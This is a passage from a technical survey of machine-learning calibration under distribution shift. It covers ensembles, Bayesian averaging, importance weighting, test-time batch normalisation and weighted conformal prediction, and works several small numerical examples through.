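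Averaging several models doesn't guarantee better calibration. An ensemble's confidence in its prediction can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Both effects reduce overconfidence but worsen underconfidence. If each network is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, the ensemble might be right 92% of the time with a confidence of 0.87, which is 5 points too low. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once their members are properly calibrated.

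Hein and colleagues proved that, very far from the training data, almost every ReLU network gives some class a probability close to 1. Different networks may predict different classes, so an ensemble's confidence approaches the share of its members that predict the most common one. That share is 0.6 if three of five networks agree, but if all five agree, the ensemble is as confident as a single network.

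### Deep ensembles, dropout and Bayesian averaging

The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random initialization. Ensembles commonly use five networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout normally applies only during training, but here the engineer keeps it on at prediction time and averages the predictions from many runs on each input. The dropout rate affects both how well the network trains and how much its predictions vary, so it is hard to set.

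Bayesian model averaging starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that describes which weights w are plausible before training. The training data D then turn it into a posterior:

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w)

where p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The prediction for a new input x averages over all possible weights:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

The average is less confident when the plausible weights give different predictions for x than when they give similar ones. For the small network whose logit gap was 2x, suppose the data leave the slope uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 1. About 2.3% of the plausible slopes are then negative. Far from the data, networks with a positive slope are almost certain of one class and the rest are almost certain of the other, so the average's confidence approaches 0.977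 instead of 1.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a realistic network, so researchers average over a limited number of samples of the weights. Variational inference draws these samples from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) generates them by simulating a path through the space of weights, and can come much closer to the true posterior, but it is extremely slow.

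| Method | What it averages | Training cost | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | Networks from different random starts | M times one network | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with different units switched off | One network | One pass per sample |
| Variational inference | Draws from a simple distribution over weights | One network with twice the parameters | One pass per draw |
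| HMC | Draws from close to the true posterior | Hours on eight processors, even for small networks | One pass per draw |

Deep ensembles have generally beaten dropout and variational inference in benchmarks, including the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the variety of solutions in an ensemble. Networks trained from different random starts reach distinct solutions separated by regions of high loss, whereas dropout and variational inference usually explore the area around only one. If they are right, a better approximation to the posterior, which covers more solutions, should also be more reliable under shift.

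### An accurate Bayesian average that fails

HMC experiments contradicted that expectation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary images, the HMC average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was 44% accurate, while the single network was 69% accurate.

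Izmailov and colleagues found similar failures with smaller networks. On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When they tested convolutional digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and the single network. These results concern accuracy, and the Bayesian average was not necessarily overconfident when it was wrong, because averaging over very different networks also spreads out the probabilities.

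### The dead-pixel lemma

The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every image. A unit j in the first hidden layer computes

zⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is its weight and bⱼ is a constant. If xᵢ is zero in every training image, wᵢⱼ never affects a prediction, so p(D|w) does not depend on it. Suppose the prior also treats this weight as independent of the others. With W₋ standing for all the other weights, the posterior is

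p(W₋, wᵢⱼ | D) ∝ p(D|W₋) p(W₋) × p(wᵢⱼ)

The last factor is the prior. The training data contain no information about this weight, so each draw from the posterior samples it from the prior.

Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds the single most probable set of weights. If the prior is centred on zero, training sets wᵢⱼ to zero, so the network ignores the pixel whatever its value.

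Suppose fog gives 100 corner pixels the value 0.5, and the prior for their weights has a standard deviation of 0.2. The pixels then add a random amount to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 × √100 = 1, whereas in the ordinary network they add nothing.

Averaging many draws does not cancel this noise, because the unit is not linear. If its input without noise is −1, its output should be zero, but with noise it switches on in about 16% of draws and its average output is 0.083. Errors like this occur in many units and pass through the later layers. In a linear model with a normal prior, they would cancel, and the Bayesian average would match the single best fit.

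The same thing happens whenever training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading in training. Their contribution to a unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

The second term is always zero in training, so the training data don't constrain w₁ − w₂. If one sensor later fails, the difference between the readings is multiplied by a random weight. Izmailov and colleagues proved the general result for fully connected layers and a version for convolutional layers that applies to small image patches. This explanation fits their results, since noise breaks such relations between inputs and was especially harmful, while rotating or moving digits largely preserves them and did less damage.

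Deep ensembles avoid the Bayesian average's problem because weight decay brings each member's weights for the dead pixels close to zero. Without weight decay, those weights would keep their random starting values, and the ensemble would have much the same problem.

### Two priors for inputs that never varied

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that makes weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. For the first layer they use

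w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance σ², the prior variance of the weights is ασ² + ε. For a dead pixel, this variance is only ε, so fog in the corners has little effect. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles in two of the main tests, particularly on noise and on new datasets. They still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the prior alone improved a convolutional network on MNIST only a little. HMC also requires so much computation that the tests were limited to small networks.

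Slavutsky and Blei draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar example. They argue that a new feature value should make a model less certain, because coefficients that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions there. Suppose a logistic regression has a feature x₂ that equals 0.5 for every training input. The data then determine β₀ + 0.5β₂, but neither coefficient separately, so the pairs (β₀, β₂) = (0, 0) and (−2, 4) fit equally well. At x₂ = 1 they give log-odds of 0 and 2, or probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88 if nothing else contributes.

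Their prior depends on the new input x* as well as the training inputs. For two classes it simplifies to

p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ, x*) ∝ p*(1 − p*) × Πᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, and pᵢ and p* are the probabilities that these weights give to class 1 for training input i and for x*. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary examples of every input, one with each label. Weights that give x* a probability of 0.99 receive about 25 times less support from the factor p*(1 − p*) than weights that give it 0.5. Training inputs also have real labels to offset this pull, but an unfamiliar x* has none nearby.

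At full strength, the prior would also distort predictions for familiar inputs. If an input has one real label, 1, and the prior adds two imaginary labels, 0 and 1, a flexible model would give label 1 a probability of 2/3. In their classification experiments, Slavutsky and Blei used a weight of 0.005 or less for the term that ties the model to the prior.

The method also has to learn how to respond to shifts without any examples of them. Slavutsky and Blei draw many small samples from the training data, so that the mix of inputs differs by chance between samples, and penalize models whose loss varies from one sample to another. They prove that if the training data cover the future test distribution, a large enough set of samples will probably include at least one that resembles it. But the number of samples their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of bins used to describe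 the inputs, and their classification experiments used 10 to 30.

In a simulated test that left the middle of the input range out of training, the method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for three methods based on distance from the training data. On corrupted photographs and pictures of faces, it was the most accurate of the four. However, the study reports no calibration error for those tests and does not compare the method with deep ensembles.

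When an input starts to vary after training, whether a classifier should ignore it or become less certain depends on what the input means. Fog in the corner of an image doesn't affect which digit the image shows, so the classifier should ignore it. A blood measurement that was normal in every training patient may matter a great deal when it becomes abnormal. The classifier cannot distinguish these two cases from the training data.

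### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Other researchers have tried to make ensembles cheaper. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix W per layer, and member i multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix built from two short vectors:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million.

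*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with other methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This is zero if all members give the same probabilities, and 0.58 for the three networks in the opening example. The corrupted images are at the highest of five severity levels.

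| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed, and it was almost as badly calibrated as the single network. In a smaller test on MNIST, its members had nearly identical weights. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that the method's inventors, who reported better results, used larger networks and trained them for longer. Sharing weights may also explain why averaging five classifiers on top of one encoder helped only a little in *Beyond Accuracy*.

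BatchEnsemble did better on other kinds of data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) predicted Californian house prices after removing extreme values of two features from the training set. On the removed cases, BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble both had a typical error of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for a single network and for dropout. The variance between BatchEnsemble's members rose from 0.001 to 0.073, which shows that they were distinct models, while the deep ensemble's rose to 0.386. Yet the single network had the best calibration scores, with and without the shift. On unshifted data, all the models already overstated their uncertainty, and disagreement between ensemble members added to it.

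Disagreement can also disappear when each model is itself an average. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that separate ensembles agree more as each one grows. If the standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.4 across single networks, it is 0.04 across averages of 100 networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar effect in large networks, which may behave like many smaller ones combined. Close agreement between large models is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

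### Sleep scoring in new laboratories and species

Most of these tests use artificial corruption. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, October 2026) used natural shifts. The task is to label each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The researchers trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested on five other groups, including mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats.

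The study compared nine methods on two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, then averages the predictions from weights drawn from that distribution. MultiSWAG does this for ten separately trained networks. The Laplace method treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The table gives Brier scores, with those for shifted data averaged over the five groups.

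| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.094 | 0.242 | 0.081 | 0.215 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.094 | 0.239 | 0.081 | 0.210 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.094 | 0.242 | 0.081 | 0.215 |
| SWAG | 0.069 | 0.198 | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.070 | 0.162 | 0.073 | 0.187 |
| MultiSWAG (10 networks) | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.068 | 0.193 |

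Averaging helped more on shifted data than on familiar data, and combining separately trained networks usually helped most. SWAG got much of the benefit with a single training run. But combining ten networks did not always bring a large gain. An ensemble of ten CNN-GRU networks, each using the average of its weights from late in training, scored 0.209 on shifted data, about the same as temperature scaling.

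Part of the gain came from greater accuracy. For U-Sleep, the deep ensemble raised the F1 score from 76.0 to 82.1 on shifted data. The F1 score here is an accuracy measure that gives each sleep stage equal weight. The reliability diagrams show that averaging often reduced overconfidence, but some methods became underconfident in some groups. Four of the five groups had only four to eight recordings each. The scorers and their rules may also have differed between groups, so p(y|x) may have changed as well as p(x).

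### Epistemic uncertainty or simply lower confidence

Ensembles are usually said to work because disagreement among their members represents epistemic uncertainty, which a single network cannot express. Jain and Bates (2025) support this explanation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data, using several random seeds for each version, and separated the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the seeds. On four image and text datasets, the part due to the data averaged between 0.21 and 0.55 times the part due to the seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, therefore captured most of the total. However, their main experiments used no shifted data, and their theory assumes that the model family contains the true model.

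Abe and colleagues tested the explanation on shifted images. Ensemble members disagreed more on these than on ordinary images, but among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for shifted and ordinary data. The members disagreed more under shift because each had become less certain, so a single network's uncertainty already provided much of the same information.

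A larger network could also match an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one larger network had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.76 on the new version. Across many designs, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data. But a larger network is not always a substitute for an ensemble, since Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's filters did not help under heavier corruption.

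These findings are compatible, because disagreement can reflect real epistemic uncertainty and still be largely predictable from one network's own probabilities. For calibration, the main effect of disagreement is to lower confidence. If the models in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence on corrupted images was 88.1% for the single network and 78.1% for the deep ensemble. Confidence then fell by 10 points while accuracy rose by only 1.7, so lower confidence accounts for most of the improvement in ECE. On ordinary images, confidence fell by at most 3 points. Averaging therefore lowered confidence mainly where it was too high, which makes it more useful than an equal reduction everywhere. In the sleep study, greater accuracy probably accounted for more of the gain.

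Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal every kind of uncertainty. Sørensen and colleagues tested whether a model's entropy could identify windows that two human scorers had labelled differently. Averaging did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because those windows are inherently ambiguous and adding networks cannot resolve them.

Averaging also does not correct errors that come from something the members have in common, like the shared mistakes in the ObjectNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues. Abe and colleagues combined networks with different architectures and similar accuracy, but these mixed ensembles did no better on shifted images than expected from their performance on familiar images.

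## Reweighting and adaptation with unlabelled test inputs

Averaging several networks makes no use of the inputs a classifier receives after training, but its developer usually has many of these inputs, unlabelled. They can be enough to correct calibration under covariate shift, because only the frequency of each input has changed. The developer can estimate the density ratio and use it to reweight old labelled examples so that they resemble the new data. This works poorly when the two distributions are far apart, and some newer methods avoid using the ratio.

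### The importance-weighting identity

Let ℓ(x, y) be any quantity that depends on an input and its label, such as the log loss of a prediction. Its average over the test distribution is

E_test[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p_t(x) p(y|x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x) gives

E_test[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) w(x) p_s(x) p(y|x) dy dx = E_train[w(X) ℓ(X, Y)]

The last step requires the covariate shift assumption, because p_s(x) p(y|x) is the training distribution only if p(y|x) is the same for training and test data. The division also requires p_s(x) to be positive wherever test inputs occur.

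Suppose the clinic has 1,000 calibration patients from the training year, 800 young and 200 old. After the retirement village opens, each young patient gets a weight of 0.25 and each old patient a weight of 4. This reweighting changes the constant model's risk estimate from 0.2 to the correct 0.5 and requires no new diagnoses.

The price is precision, because 200 old patients now carry 80% of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call a popular heuristic:

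n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the clinic, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16) ≈ 308. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, the same as an estimate from 308 newly diagnosed patients. With 1,000 newly diagnosed patients, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

Kimura and Hino describe two ways to make the weights less extreme. One raises w to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other replaces w with the relative ratio w / (1 − λ + λw), which cannot exceed 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, both give old patients four times the weight of young ones in this example, instead of 16 times.

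| Old patient's weight relative to a young one's | Estimated prevalence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| 4 (λ = 0.5) | 0.35 | 640 |
| 16 (full weighting) | 0.50 | 308 |

The milder weights leave an error of 0.15, which is not worth accepting with 1,000 patients but could be with ten.

### Density ratios from a classifier

For inputs such as photographs, the usual way to estimate w is to train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell training inputs from test inputs. This requires no class labels. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, and g(x) is the true probability that x came from the training data, then

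g(x) = 1 / (1 + w(x)), so w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

If the training and test sets differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of training inputs divided by the number of test inputs. For example, suppose the clinic pools 1,000 records from the training year, 200 of them for elderly patients, with 500 from this year, 400 of them for elderly patients. The odds that an elderly patient's record in the pool is from this year are 400/200, or 2. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives the correct weight of 4.

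The discriminator's probabilities have to be calibrated. An example's weight is 49 if g(x) is 0.02 and 99 if g(x) is 0.01, so an error of one percentage point can double the example's influence. The developer has held-out inputs from both distributions, so ordinary recalibration works for the discriminator. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) apply temperature scaling to the discriminator before they estimate weights from its output.

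Kernel mean matching chooses the weights directly, without a discriminator, so that the weighted training inputs and the test inputs have nearly the same averages over a very large set of features. The developer can also cap the weights. For distributions that are far apart, Kimura and Hino describe a method that builds a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours, which are easier to estimate than the overall ratio.

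### Large and unbounded ratios

Even when the training data cover every kind of test input, the amount of data needed grows with the size of the ratio. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, gave the first guarantees for estimating test averages with ratios from logistic regression, a standard choice of discriminator. If both distributions belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes normal distributions), a number of samples proportional to

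B⁴ D / ε⁸

is enough to estimate the average of a bounded function to within ε. Here D is the number of parameters and B limits how far apart the distributions are. Halving the permitted error multiplies this number by 256. It is an upper limit, so practice may be kinder, but it shows how little theory promises for a method in such wide use. Their algorithm discards training examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold, accepting a small bias so that a few examples cannot dominate.

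The density ratio w can be unbounded without doing much harm. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs with density −ln x. The ratio is also −ln x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero. But the average of w² over the training distribution is only 2, so weighting roughly halves the effective sample size. If the test density were 1/(2√x) instead, the average of w² would be infinite.

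This difference turns out to be decisive. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studied weighted shares, such as the weighted share of calibration examples whose score is below some value. With known weights, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of calibration examples, if and only if

E_train[w²] = 1 + χ²

is finite. The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the test and training distributions, and the largest value of w plays no role. For the clinic E_train[w²] is 3.25, and 1,000/3.25 is the 308 found above. When it is infinite, progress is slower. In one case that Pournaderi analyses, the error shrinks roughly as 1/m^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

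Liu and colleagues estimate unbounded ratios by first estimating the relative ratio, which is bounded, then capping it slightly below its maximum and converting it back. The cap is necessary because small differences near the maximum become large differences in weight. At λ = 0.5, for example, the maximum is 2, and relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.99 correspond to weights of 99 and 199. The guarantees are for regression and require slightly more than a finite average of w². They also require the number of unlabelled inputs to grow faster than the number of labelled ones, which is often realistic.

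Comparing features instead of raw inputs can also shrink the ratios. Park and colleagues train a network to produce features on which a discriminator can hardly distinguish the two distributions. This can remove information that the correction needs. A feature that ignored age would have the same distribution in both years at the clinic, so every weight would be 1 and the constant model's estimate would stay at 0.2. The covariate shift assumption has to hold for the features, and Johansson and colleagues showed that it can fail for them even when it holds for the inputs.

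### Weighted recalibration

Any recalibration method that minimises an average loss can use these weights. Weighted temperature scaling chooses the T that minimises

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × (−ln p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ))

over the labelled calibration set, where p_T is the rescaled probability. In the earlier two-class network, every logit gap was 4 and accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. Correct weights would make the weighted accuracy on the calibration set 60%, and the fit would find T ≈ 9.9 instead of 1.82.

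Park and colleagues show what happens when the weights are only estimates ŵ. For the squared error of the probabilities,

test error = E_train[ŵ × error] + E_train[(w − ŵ) × error]

The developer can minimise the first term but cannot calculate the second, because w is unknown. The second term is small if the weights are accurate on average, particularly where the classifier makes large errors.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, tested both situations. They first built two-class datasets from CIFAR-10 and changed the class proportions, so they knew the correct weights. When the proportions went from 1:4 to 4:1, ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.124 on the test data. Weighted temperature scaling reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.027 achieved with labelled test data. Changing class proportions is label shift, but it is also covariate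 shift if every image's class is unambiguous, because p(y|x) is then 0 or 1 both before and after the change.

They then estimated the weights with a discriminator on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). Training on one style and testing on another gives 12 tasks. The table shows their published ECE values averaged over these tasks. Platt scaling here fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs, so it has many more parameters than temperature scaling.

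| | No recalibration | Unweighted | Weighted | Fitted on labelled test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |

Weighting improved temperature scaling on six of the 12 tasks and worsened it on the other six. It improved Platt scaling on 11 tasks and made no difference on one, but most of that improvement came from undoing damage that unweighted Platt scaling had caused. Most of the benefit that the correct weights brought in the first experiment did not appear in this one.

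Pampari and Ermon also added random noise to correct weights. With enough noise, weighted recalibration did worse than no recalibration. On very small calibration sets, weighted recalibration could do worse than unweighted recalibration, as expected from its effective sample size. They conclude that better density ratio estimates are crucial for the method.

### Matching averages within level sets

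According to Dong and colleagues, a calibrated classifier stays calibrated after a shift if the average true probability at each score stays the same. They derive the expectation consistency loss from this condition and use it to retrain the network so that its scores meet the condition. The method does not reweight examples and needs no density ratio.

The extra output layer that estimates p(y|x) trains while the layers below it are frozen. The method then sorts training and test inputs into bins by the network's score. In each bin j it averages the estimated probabilities over the training inputs, giving a_j, and over the test inputs, giving b_j. The loss is

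L = Σⱼ (share of test inputs in bin j) × ‖a_j − b_j‖

The clinic's constant model puts all patients in one bin, where the average risk is 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time, so its loss is 0.3. The age model puts young and old patients in separate bins and has a loss of zero. Minimising the loss therefore pushes a network to separate inputs with different risks. Training combines this loss with ordinary log loss, which keeps the network calibrated on the training distribution.

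Two details make this workable for neural networks. First, each input belongs partly to several nearby bins, because hard boundaries would provide no gradient for training. Second, the method keeps running estimates of a_j and b_j, because networks train on small batches, and the distance between two noisy batch averages tends to be too large even when the true averages agree.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three digit datasets: MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained on two and tested on the third. The table shows ECE for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) describes TransCal as a form of weighted temperature scaling. DRL trains for the worst case among a range of distributions, and PseudoCal calibrates on blends of test images.

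| | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.273 | 0.229 | 0.619 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.227 | 0.613 |
| TransCal | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.637 |
| DRL | 0.223 | 0.155 | 0.237 |
| PseudoCal | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.524 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.215 |
| Calibrated with test labels | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Weighting barely helped, probably because house numbers look so different from handwritten digits that few training images warrant a high weight. The new loss did best in all three columns, though PseudoCal was slightly better with another network on USPS (0.050 versus 0.053). Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points.

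An ECE of 0.215 is still very poor, and 20 times what would be achieved with test labels. The estimate of p(y|x) is probably the weak point. If the extra output layer assigns high probability to wrong labels for house numbers, the averages can match while the confidence stays too high. The method also needs test inputs during training, so the model must be retrained for every new shift.

### Recomputing batch normalisation on test data

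A much cheaper kind of adaptation changes no weights. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output, which is one of the patterns the layer responds to:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant. Developers normally fix μ and σ² after training. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) instead recalculate them on each batch of test inputs.

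Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog raises all its values by 3. If the network normalises with the training statistics, later layers receive values around 3, which were rare in training. Statistics recalculated from the foggy images centre the values on 0 again. Nado and colleagues found that the Brier score got worse as the internal values moved further from their training range, and that recalculating the statistics largely brought the values back. This did not make the network needlessly confident, because the realigned values tended to fall in regions where the network was uncertain.

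On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with batches of 500, the Brier score of ensembles that used this method hardly changed as corruption became more severe. On ImageNet-C, the method set a record for networks with no extra data augmentation or changes to training. But Nado and colleagues report mixed results for pretrained networks and weaker results on more natural shifts.

The clinic example suggests a reason for the second failure. Suppose one channel is 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. In training its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.4, so normalization turns old patients into 2 and young ones into −0.5. A logistic regression on these values can reproduce the age model exactly. After the shift the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.4. Normalizing with the recalculated statistics turns old patients into 0.5 and young ones into −2, so the predicted risk falls from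 0.6 to 0.24 for old patients and from 0.1 to 0.02 for young ones. The age model needed no correction, so the new risks are too low. Removing the effect of fog helps because fog changes every image in a similar way and is irrelevant to the label, but here the adaptation removes real information about who the patients are.

The method also makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch, and it does not apply to networks without batch normalisation, including most transformers. Later test-time adaptation methods also update some of the network's parameters on test batches. Tent, an influential method from 2021, updates them to reduce the entropy of the predictions. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so this makes an overconfident network more overconfident unless accuracy also rises.

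### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, replaces the single probability with a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 80%. It works even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it doesn't correct them.

In split conformal prediction, the developer trains the classifier on one part of the data and keeps another part for calibration. Each calibration example gets a score that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, for example one minus that probability. With n calibration examples and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

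If the nine calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the target is 80%, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.8. The set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two labels.

If the new example comes from the same distribution as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is among the eight lowest with probability 0.8, in which case the set contains the true label. This argument holds for any classifier, but it fails when the new example comes from a different distribution.

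### Weighted prediction sets

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the argument with the density ratio. Each calibration score gets a share of the total weight

w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

and the new input x gets the share w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). Nobody knows the new input's true score, so the method places its share at infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. If w is the true density ratio, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α on the test distribution. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing.

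Suppose the seven lowest of the nine scores belong to young patients, with weight 0.25, and the two highest to old patients, with weight 4. The next patient is old. The total weight is 1.75 + 8 + 4 = 13.75, and the nine calibration patients account for only 9.75 / 13.75 = 71% of it. The accumulated share therefore never reaches 80% at a finite score, so the threshold moves from 0.8 to infinity and the set contains every label.

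That set is valid but uninformative, because two old patients are too few to support an 80% guarantee for a mostly old population. For a young patient, the total weight would be 10 and the threshold would be 0.9. With ten times as many calibration patients and the same pattern of scores, the threshold would be 0.9 for old patients too.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, using prediction intervals instead of sets of labels and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with the true ratio and to 91.0% with an estimated one. Weighting also made coverage vary more between repetitions, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the increase.

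This test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. When the researchers used a random forest as the discriminator, they had to keep its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, because about 2% of the weights would otherwise have been infinite. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the guarantee depends on knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well.

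Lei and Candès showed that using estimated weights ŵ instead of the true weights w can lower coverage by at most half the average of |ŵ − w| over the training distribution. If the clinic used 3.6 and 0.35 in place of 4 and 0.25, coverage would fall by at most 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08, so with an 80% target it would still be at least 72%.

For molecules, whose descriptions have many dimensions, *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) replaces the discriminator with kernel mean matching and caps the weights. The paper reports that this more than halved the gap between actual and target coverage compared with existing methods. Its bound on the gap has one term for the remaining mismatch between the distributions and another that shrinks as 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 308 and 95% certainty, the second term alone is about 0.35,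 so the bound explains the trade-off between the two terms but is too loose to certify a clinic's predictions.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The conformal guarantee averages over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that about half of all large calibration sets give less than the target coverage, even without a shift. The shortfall can be large when the set is small. With nine calibration scores and a target of 80%, about one set in five gives coverage below 70%.

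The remedy is to aim higher than the coverage one needs. Without a shift, the probability that coverage falls short of its target by more than γ is at most exp(−2mγ²) for m calibration examples. If no weight exceeds B, one version for weighted data is

exp(−2mγ² / B²)

Suppose a developer wants 95% coverage for 95% of calibration sets, and B is 4, as in the clinic. This bound requires about 9,600 calibration examples before the adjusted prediction sets exclude any label. A sharper bound in the same paper requires about 1,100.

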